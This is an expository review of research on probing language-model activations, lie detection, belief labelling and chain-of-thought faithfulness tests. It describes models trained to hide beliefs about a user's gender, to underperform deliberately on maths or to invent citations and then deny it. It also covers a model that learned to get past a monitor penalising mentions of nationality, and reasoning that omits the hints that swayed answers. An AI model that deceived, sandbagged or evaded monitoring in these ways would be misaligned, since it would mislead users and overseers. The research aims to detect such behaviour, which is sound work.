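Villuri and colleagues first studied free generation, where many of the earlier claims arose. They asked models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of premises, then fitted probes to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Their no-access baseline used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

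| Source of the correctness labels | AUROC of ten answer features | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap with the expected conclusion | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Two stronger language models, strict standard (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Two stronger language models, lenient standard (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Here 4B means four billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The scores come from transfer tests, which use different problems from the ones used to fit the predictors. Adding the activations to the ten features did not help, because these models often failed by writing fragments or half-conclusions, and the text alone showed that something was wrong.

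The keyword labels also favored longer, more complete answers, which tend to share more words with the expected conclusion whether or not they are right. The activations carry information about length and wording, so a probe can predict the keyword labels without any information about whether the conclusion follows. Testing on new problems doesn't expose this, because length and word overlap are correlated there too. When the stronger models replaced the keywords as judges, the share of answers counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

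Villuri and colleagues did not rerun the earlier studies, so the table does not show that ten features would have matched Orgad and colleagues' probes. Trivia answers are short, and a wrong city name may look as complete as the right one. The result does show that a high probe score in this setting is not enough to establish that activations contain anything extra during free generation. As Villuri and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that they contain nothing extra.

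Other recent studies have measured what activations add to information that is easier to obtain, with mixed results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes for correctness with features of the prompt. The probes did 2.4 percentage points better than the prompt features across all items, but 2.5 points worse on obscure ones. The paper points out that whether a model will refuse a question must be encoded in its late activations, because they produce the refusal, but the model need not represent whether its answer is correct.

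How much a probe appears to add depends heavily on the strength of the baseline. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model was sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. It beat a classifier based on the words of the text by 0.11 in AUROC. It beat a baseline fitted to the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the model is, by only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). The paper recommends comparing probes with fitted baselines on the same cases by default. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combines several output-based signals into one baseline. Adding activations to that baseline helped little on one task but still helped on multiple-choice questions. Removing some of the output signals could make the activations seem more valuable while making the combined predictor worse.

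In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on activations from before the model stated an answer predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.683. A baseline using output probabilities and six features of the question reached 0.681, and adding the activations raised that by about 0.05. In 73 pairs of right and wrong attempts at the same question, the probe favoured the right attempt 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the probe had learned more than which questions are hard.

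*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger advantage. Using only the first step of a model's reasoning, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.787, 0.197 higher than that of a classifier that read the text of the same step. But the classifier relied on word frequencies, so a language model reading the same text might have narrowed the gap.

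### A model that always answers YES

To rule out clues in the answer's wording, Villuri and colleagues switched to questions with one-word answers. They gave a model premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 candidates were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning. For example, one valid conclusion was that an application builds successfully and a module counts as tested, and its invalid counterpart swapped the application and the module. The candidates therefore have exact fact labels.

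The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even though the researchers always tested it on a logical structure left out of the probe's training data. The probe couldn't have been detecting the model's answer, because the answer never varied. This looks like a clear case of a model whose activations contain information about validity that is missing from its answers.

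But the model's output contains more than the word YES. The margin $m$ varied between conclusions and was usually higher for valid ones. It separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without any training or access to the activations. The model answered YES every time because all the margins were above zero. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, a distance that Villuri and colleagues call the *threshold offset*.

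Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.2, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.7 and 2.4. The margins rank both valid conclusions above both invalid ones, but the model answers YES to all four because it compares each margin with zero. If it answered YES only to margins above 2.93, it would get all four right.

That number, 2.93, is roughly the threshold Villuri and colleagues found for Qwen3-0.6B. They fitted this single parameter on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. It did not reach 100% because the margins of valid and invalid conclusions overlap. Setting the threshold at the median margin, so that the model answers YES to half of the candidates, worked equally well. This method needs no labels, but it does rely on knowing that half of the conclusions are valid.

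Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as the new threshold. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, and accuracy rose to about 82%. The ranking of the conclusions stayed broadly similar, so the examples seem to have helped mainly by moving the margins relative to zero, not by making the model much better at logic.

Larger models had less to repair:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
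|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when the model must pick YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to about 0.01. A researcher who compared the probe only with the model's replies would have found a large gap in the 0.6B model and a smaller one in the 8B model, but most of each gap was not caused by information missing from the output.

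Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to diagnose why a model answers no better than chance. If the margin ranks the cases well, the problem is the threshold. If only the probe ranks them well, the information is present but doesn't reach the output. If neither does, the probe has found nothing that the output lacks. To test the diagnosis, they described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. The wrong positions were the correct endpoints of other routes, so the position alone gave no clue. The 0.6B model again always answered YES. On routes of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both near chance. On routes of two or three moves, they scored 0.587 and 0.704.

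For the short routes, the margin was only slightly better than guessing and missed most of what the probe found. This weakens the broader claim that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output scores. A threshold offset can't explain all the earlier results either. Azaria and Mitchell noticed that OPT favoured "true" and corrected for this by comparing each reply with the average, yet prompting still scored about 54%. Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings, which don't change when every score shifts by the same amount.

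More of those gaps may arise because the probe is trained to answer the questions and the model is not. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that probes beat direct questions on three datasets, often because the probes' confidence better matched their accuracy. On two of the datasets, the probe was rarely confidently right when the model was confidently wrong. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself to answer the questions, it beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two datasets and lost by 1.7 on the third.

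Villuri and colleagues tested models of at most eight billion parameters on synthetic tasks in English. They don't know whether the same pattern holds for natural questions with less certain labels. Some of the probe's success on the logic task came from the candidates, since a probe scored 0.817 when the model saw the conclusion without its premises, compared with 0.962 when it saw the right premises.

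### Did the model or the probe do the work?

With fact labels, a flexible probe with enough training data might also learn to compute the fact from information about the input in the activations, as probes on randomised networks do. Azaria and Mitchell checked for this by shuffling the true and false labels. Their probe reached 62.5% accuracy on the shuffled training data, compared with 86.4% on the real data, so it could not simply memorise the labels.

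In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) turned this idea into a standard test. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then built a *control task* by giving each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. "Run", for example, keeps its tag whether it is a noun or a verb. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise the tags. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

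A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second could have achieved much of its score by memorising words.

The control is imperfect because a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the activations identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that high accuracy on random tags can therefore reflect information in the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

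Researchers have adapted control tasks to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought will help a model answer directly when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only their position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

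A probe can pass a control task and still rely on the model's answer. An answer's length is a real property of the text, so a probe that uses it to predict correctness will fail on random labels, just as a good probe should. A researcher who uses correctness labels therefore needs both a control task and a baseline that predicts correctness from the answer and its probabilities.

### Decodable or used

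Even a selective probe that beats every baseline shows only that information is *decodable* from the activations, not that the model *uses* it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a model seems not to use decodable information. On trials where the model output the wrong value, a probe at the last layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected from guessing. The probe wasn't decoding the model's answer, because that answer was wrong on all of these trials. The paper calls the right value "present but not used".

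A researcher can test whether the model uses the information by removing it and checking whether the output changes, or by steering the model, which means adding more of it. But steering can be circular. If a probe at the last layer has learned the direction $u$, adding $c$ times $u$ to the activation raises the margin by $c\,u^{\top}u$. A large enough $c$ will turn any NO into YES, whatever the probe's labels were supposed to represent.

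Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried removal on a published probe for true and false statements. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly and split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's True–False margin responded to it. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

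Removing features that ranked highly in both rankings changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe therefore relied largely on features that had little effect on the answer.

The difference between the first two groups is partly a result of how the features were selected, because the researchers chose the shared features for their estimated effect on the margin. The difference was also smaller when they chose the features on one half of the data and removed them on the other. In that test, removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

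In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features turned 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the features control the output, but it makes the changes harder to interpret. Lowering every margin by the same amount would also turn answers from True to False, even if the model distinguished true statements from false ones as well as before. To check whether the removal took away information about truth, a researcher could compare the margin's AUROC for separating true from false statements before and after, since a uniform shift would leave it unchanged.

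## Can a model's beliefs be labelled from what it says?

Fact labels suit a truth probe, but a lie detector needs labels that also reflect what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a common definition in which a model lies when it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. A researcher can look up whether the statement is false but can't look up what the model believes.

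Suppose a model acting as a film studio's publicist tells a customer that a scathing review was positive. Three different situations could produce this same reply. The model may have read the review correctly and be lying. It may have misread the review and made an honest mistake. Or training may have taught it to call every review of the studio's films positive, and it has no view about this one.

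### The regress

The obvious way to find out what the model believes is to ask it, but this leads in a circle:

1. The researcher asks the same model, without the publicist role, about the review. It answers "negative", so the publicist's reply looks like a lie.
2. This assumes that the second answer was sincere and that the model held the same belief in both conversations. For support, the researcher reads the publicist's chain of thought, which includes "the review is negative, but I should protect the studio".
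3. The chain of thought is also an output, and may not reflect what produced the reply. The researcher therefore decides to fit a probe for belief to the activations.
4. To fit the probe, the researcher needs examples of statements that the model believes and statements that it doesn't. Those are the labels that were missing in step 1.

Cooney and colleagues write that "demonstrating an alternative belief is itself a form of lie detection". Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method already detects. A detector's score on these tests may overstate how well it would catch lies that no current method can find.

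### Why strategic deception is even harder to label

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a narrower category, *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To apply this label, a researcher needs to know the system's goals as well as its beliefs. A poker player who bluffs to mislead an opponent fits the definition. A stick insect doesn't, because it misleads predators without planning to, and neither does a dog that whines at the door only because whining has got it into the garden before.

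It can be hard to tell which of these a model resembles. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been planning to get past the monitor, or just picked up a habit of harsher wording.

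Role-play causes a second problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. In one scenario, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but it also narrated its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. The benchmark would count this as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. It rarely did so for prompts from real applications.

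Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. Gemini dropped the Qwen identity easily when the prompt had instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", and it almost always dropped a character from the MASK scenarios when told to stop role-playing. If telling Gemini that it was Qwen really changed its belief, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, even though it contradicts what Gemini says in a neutral conversation.

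Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps to predict what the system does. But such predictions also depend on what the system wants. We can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything, and in a conversation its only actions are more statements.

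### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. The first is to look for statements the model believes to be false, whether or not it means to deceive anyone. Researchers then don't need to know the model's goals, but they still need to know its beliefs. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase might know they are wrong, or it might have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right.

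A second method is to take labels from the chain of thought. An explicit plan to deceive is good evidence of deception in current models, which struggle to carry out complex deception without writing out their reasoning. However, this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write out its plan, so a test that uses these labels can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of written plans.

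A third option is to train a chosen belief into a model, for example with synthetic documents that present a false claim as fact. Slocum and colleagues found that this sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially when the claim is implausible. Researchers therefore have to check for the belief as they would in any other model.

Researchers could also study models that act as agents, whose actions may contradict their words, but real cases tend to have more possible explanations than constructed ones. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception, but point out that nobody could confirm this without labelled examples of strategic deception.

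### Reasons to expect progress

Some researchers who work on lie detection accept these difficulties but remain optimistic, largely because of the first workaround. They think it is possible to measure whether a model believes many plain factual statements. If a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia however the question is phrased, defends the claim when challenged and relies on it when planning a trip to parliament, there is little reason to doubt that the model believes it. It would be valuable to know when a model says something it believes to be false, even without knowing why. Smith and colleagues also don't regard the difficulties as insurmountable.

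Some uses of a detector don't need belief labels. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that detectors will be one of many tools for finding harmful behaviour, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. To test the weak hope, researchers can train a model to do something harmful and measure whether the detector helps to catch it, which only requires knowing what the model did.

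Games offer another reference. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* lists games such as Liar's Poker among researchers' proposals, because it is clear who is deceiving whom. Smith and colleagues suggest giving a detector to one of two equally able players. Without it, each should win half the time, so if the player with the detector wins 60% of games, the detector has raised that player's win rate by 10 percentage points. This test doesn't require anyone to label individual statements. But in a game where one role has to lie, the detector might only be recognising the role, so researchers would need to test it on other games too.

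### Asking neutrally, then under pressure

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. They asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief. Then they asked again under pressure, for instance by having the model play a celebrity family's publicist and asking about a relative's criminal conviction. If the two answers conflicted, they treated the second as a candidate lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates, with access to the correct answers and other details of the task.

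The review changed about 25% of the labels. Many of the changes concerned *sycophancy*, where a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion. An unsure model may change its answer for no particular reason, but the original procedure counted every change towards the user's opinion as sycophancy. The review changed 46% of the labels in a related setting, which tested whether models judge a message differently when it is presented as their own.

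GPT-5 could remove weak cases, but it had no special access to the models' beliefs. It was instructed not to infer intent, and to call a reply a lie if it contradicted the evidence in the conversation or the known correct answer. Hopkins and colleagues compared its verdicts with one human annotator's on at most ten examples per category. Agreement ranged from 60% for games to 100% for sycophancy. The comparison did not include the setting with the 46% revision rate. A human who reads the same transcripts can't see the model's beliefs either.

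Hopkins and colleagues then trained Gemma-3 models to detect lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie included in the training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking an untrained model. They suggest that some of the labelled lies may have been reflexes, or that playing a role may have changed the model's beliefs. The detector would then learn to spot a change of context.

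An example shows why the 0.95 does not validate the labels. Suppose a test has 100 replies labelled as lies, all given under pressure, and 100 labelled as honest, all given without it. If 25 of the supposed lies are really honest, a perfect lie detector will flag only 75 of them. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, will be (75% + 100%)/2 = 87.5%, while a detector that only recognises pressure will score 100%.

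A third explanation applies to apparent lies about a model's own reasoning. In one setting, the researchers marked certain answers with a star and gave the model examples that taught it to follow the stars. When the model chose a wrong starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star, they labelled the justification a lie. But if the process that wrote the justification had no information about the star's influence, the model was making up a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one.

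### A fact-checker that passes as a lie detector

In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI entered a lie-detection contest whose organisers also took a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its beliefs. The group used a small language model as a judge. The judge answered each question from its own knowledge, broke the suspect model's reply into separate claims, and assessed whether the reply was deceptive. The judge achieved an average AUROC of 0.926 without access to the suspect's activations. Adding a probe and the suspect's own assessment of its reply raised the average to 0.945.

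EleutherAI asks how far this is really lie detection. When the suspect model can answer a question, its belief matches the fact, so a judge that knows the fact can find lies without knowing what the suspect believes. To distinguish lie detection from fact-checking, a test would need questions on which the suspect is mistaken, so that an honest reply would be false and a reply that contradicted the suspect's belief could be true.

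### Confessions to things that never happened

A judge can't answer questions about a model's own goals from general knowledge, and the model may not be able to answer them either. Cooney and colleagues asked an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives, deliberate underperformance and other behaviours that nobody had trained into it. Across three sets of questions, it falsely confessed 17% to 27% of the time. It answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" but no when asked if it had a "secret objective".

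On 40 questions about each of four behaviours, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed seven or eight times per behaviour, while two newer Qwen models did so at most once. This matters because researchers have built many of their deliberately deceptive models from Llama 3.3 70B. When such a model denies a behaviour it was trained to hide, it may be lying, or it may be unable to report on itself. If it confesses, the unmodified model might have done the same.

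### Thirteen models with hidden beliefs

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some treat the user as female, or as male, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others have habits that they deny, such as deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English or inventing citations. To create each one, the researchers described the behaviour in a prompt, recorded the model's reasoning and replies, and trained the model on these transcripts without the prompt. They discarded any transcript whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief.

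For example, when a user asked one of the models to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it used the feminine form "contente". When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it wrote in its chain of thought that it knew the user was female, then replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

Because the training transcripts included this kind of reasoning, the models might have learned to write it without holding the belief. The researchers tested the gender and maths models on new tasks where the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. The gender models behaved as intended in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. A model that holds the belief need not reach 100%, because it can often give a suitable answer without using the belief.

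They then tested four detectors. The *Apollo probe* reads the model's activations during its reply. The *Did-You-Lie probe* reads them when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. A third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table compares the median results of these three detectors on lies induced by a prompt and on lies from the 13 trained models.

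| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a language model that reads both the chain of thought and the reply, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this result partly follows from their setup, because they had used the chain of thought to select the training examples.

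The Apollo probe's score of 0.52 is close to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 equals that of the Did-You-Lie probe. As with the model that always answered YES, much of the failure comes from the threshold, which the researchers set using ordinary requests.

The Did-You-Lie probe's poor performance on the trained gender models is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute it to the training, because the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85 when they used a prompt to make an ordinary Qwen model hide the user's gender. Training may have made the lies harder to detect. But the prompt states the user's gender outright, whereas a trained model may not hold the belief about gender in every conversation. If it doesn't, some of the responses labelled as lies are not lies, and the probe could be right not to flag them.

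### Which checks add independent evidence?

Asking a neutral question several times helps rule out random variation. *The MASK Benchmark* does this, and does not count a contradiction as a lie if the neutral answers are inconsistent. But repetition can't correct an error that all the answers share. If Gemini said in ten different phrasings that it was Qwen, the researcher would still not know whether it believed this.

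Knowledge of how a model was trained is a more independent basis for labelling its beliefs, because it doesn't come from the model's outputs. Researchers can reasonably assume that a large model has learned that Paris is in France, or that it accepts an ordinary fact stated in its prompt. That assumption is much less safe for an implausible claim. Training a model to act on a belief also doesn't guarantee that it holds the belief, since it may have learned only the behaviour.

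A truth probe seems to avoid relying on the model's statements, because researchers can fit it to facts. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used such probes on models playing historical figures. They looked at false claims that the figure would have believed, such as, for Darwin, that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They also checked whether the model defended each claim when challenged and whether it reasoned from it in a later answer.

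Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the probe's score for these claims by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the probe's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. The trained model defended the claims 14% of the time and reasoned from them 35% of the time. A more intensive form of character training also raised the score only slightly, by 0.12, but the model then defended the claims 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time. Someone using only the probe might conclude that little had changed, even though the model's behaviour alone could suggest that it had come to believe the claims.

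Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. True statements are often likelier than false ones, so a probe fitted to facts could learn either property. False claims that a character would have believed kept higher probe scores than other false claims on the same topics, whichever method was used to induce the character. Partial belief would explain this, but so would likelihood, since a sentence about the aether fits a conversation with Darwin better than a falsehood he would have rejected. A better test would use true statements that sound unlikely and false ones that sound likely. Control tasks would not detect that a probe tracks likelihood, just as they don't detect that one relies on an answer's length.

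The best evidence of a model's belief is probably how it affects what the model does. A model trained to deny a belief about the user's gender can still reveal it in the French translation, because the task doesn't involve a question about the belief. One translation might only reflect a habit of using feminine endings, so the belief should also affect unrelated tasks, such as health advice. Models that treat users as male give weaker evidence here, because French often uses masculine forms by default.

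Even these tests only partly avoided the regress. Cooney and colleagues reported them for only 6 of the 13 models, those for gender and maths. The 94% for maths is how often the models reasoned about underperforming, and some of the gender successes appeared only in the reasoning. So the labels still depend heavily on whether a model's chain of thought reflects how it reaches its answer.

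## Do tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness measure more than consistency?

Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought reflects how a model reaches its answer by changing something and running the model again. They may add a hint to the question, damage the reasoning, insert a word into the input, or change the words cited as important in the explanation. The tests differ in what they compare the result with and in what counts as failure.

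| Test | What researchers change | Reference | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | The question, by adding a cue that points to one answer | Whether the answer moves to the hinted option | The answer moves, but the reasoning does not mention the hint |
| Truncated or corrupted reasoning | The reasoning, by cutting it short or adding a mistake | The answer after the full reasoning | The answer stays the same |
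| Filler or paraphrase | The reasoning, by replacing it with dots or rewording it | The model's accuracy | Dots alone raise accuracy, or rewording lowers it |
| Inserted word | The input, by adding a word | Whether the answer changes | The answer changes, but the explanation does not mention the word |
| Self-consistency check | The input, as the model's own explanation suggests | The model's answer in a fresh session | The answer is not the one the explanation implies |

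### Where the tests came from

Turpin and colleagues introduced hint tests for chains of thought in 2023. Their hints included a suggested answer and a series of worked examples in which the right option was always A. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate the idea by asking whether 3! equals 3 or 6. Without a hint, the model multiplies 1, 2 and 3 and answers 6. When the question suggests 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and answers 3. This reasoning fails the test because it doesn't mention the suggestion.

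Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the reasoning instead of the question. They had an assistant model with 175 billion parameters produce 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice datasets. They cut each chain off after every sentence and recorded the answer the model gave. They also had a language model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then let the assistant continue from there. In one algebra problem, the original reasoning calculated 24% of 30% and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. When the rewritten sentence used 20% instead, the assistant got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so it had clearly not ignored the reasoning.

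The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no better accuracy than omitting it, so the extra computation that a longer text allows does not alone explain the benefit of reasoning. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the wording did not encode useful information hidden from readers. On seven of the eight datasets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suspect that larger models can answer more of these questions without reasoning.

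A model that keeps its answer after a mistake is added to its reasoning may have ignored the reasoning or corrected the mistake. If someone changes the hypotenuse of the triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm from 13 to 14 cm, a good model can correct the error and still give the perimeter as 30 cm. Parcalabescu and Frank object that the test assumes the model needs its chain of thought, when the question alone may be enough. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be accurate, and that reasoning which influences the answer can still mislead. The same difficulty arises when researchers use probes to look for the final answer before the reasoning ends.

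In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into models' inputs. One model compared a caption about a musician in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit." It answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the sentence was changed to "A tall person in a blue suit," the model answered "contradiction" and explained, "A man is not a tall person." The second explanation fails the test because it omits "blue," the word that changed the answer.

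For 31% to 59% of inputs, depending on the model and dataset, Atanasova and colleagues found at least one insertion that changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. They were searching for failures and might have found more by trying more words, so these figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful. An inserted word can also shift the model's focus to another part of the sentence. If "blue" made the model treat "tall" as decisive, the odd explanation was accurate but still failed the test. The researchers think such cases are rare but did not check. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the test, with GPT writing 20 insertions for each input.

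The reverse test turned explanations into new inputs. One model produced the explanation that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When it was given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", its output was that the first sentence implies the second, which contradicts the explanation. On a task of spotting which of two sentences violates common sense, 23% to 40% of explanations failed a similar test.

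In one self-consistency check by Madsen and colleagues, the model explains a decision by proposing a small edit to the input that would reverse it. In their example, Llama 2 rejects a job applicant with a biology degree, then changes the degree to computer science. The explanation passes if the model accepts the edited application in a fresh session. Results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. For film reviews, such edits were the most faithful explanations from Llama 2, whereas lists of important words were the most faithful from Mistral. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a similar check in which the model edits its own step-by-step explanation to support a different answer, then answers from the edited text.

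A model can pass these checks without any insight into its own workings. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model would be self-consistent if it imitated people well enough both when editing a text and when classifying one, and they are willing to call that faithful.

### Hint tests on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, mention hints more often than earlier models did. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used a black square as a hint, placing it beside the right answer in some worked examples and beside one option in the final question. Of the non-reasoning models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned the square most often, in 3% of the cases where it switched to the marked option. The figures for reasoning models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Google were 17%, 25% and 35%. Later in 2025, Yanda Chen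 and colleagues used six kinds of hint and reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint and again with each kind of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across kinds of hint, the rate was lowest (35.5%) when the model was told it had given the hinted answer in an earlier conversation, and highest (79.4%) when the hint supposedly came from unauthorised access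 to the answer key.

For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judges may have used different criteria. The effect of the judge alone can be large. In Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, three methods graded the same 10,276 cases:

| Method | All hints | Hint from a professor |
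|---|---|---|
| Search for phrases that refer to the hint | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| The same search, then three language models for the remaining cases | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% |

The phrase search accepts any reference to the professor, while Sonnet was instructed to accept only reasoning that depends on the professor's opinion. Qwen3.5-27B fell from first place under the combined method to seventh under Sonnet. Percentages from studies that use different judges are therefore not comparable. Young compared the methods with one another and not with human labels, so the results do not show which is the most accurate.

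Some of the "influenced" answers may also be accidents. An unsure model might switch answers after any change to the prompt, and with only three other options, it could land on the suggested one by chance. Counting how often models switch to a wrong option that the prompt didn't suggest would give a rough estimate of such accidents.

### The objection that the tests compare only outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Each one gives the model specially prepared inputs and checks whether its outputs are consistent with each other. A model could pass even if it produced its answer through one internal process and its explanation through another, perhaps using different parameters. Its outputs might be consistent only because it learned in training to write explanations that suit its answers. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude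 that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

They also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On one task, Llama 2-7B's chains and explanations passed between 1% and 65% of the time, depending on the test. On the same task, GPT-2 always passed the hint and paraphrase tests and always failed the truncation, filler and mistake tests, because it didn't respond to the changes. Any model that ignores the changes would get the same scores, since an unchanged answer counts as faithful in the first two tests and unfaithful in the other three.

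These disagreements show that the tests measure different things. Some of the tests may still provide evidence about faithfulness, but finding out which ones do would require an independent reference, such as models with planted mechanisms.

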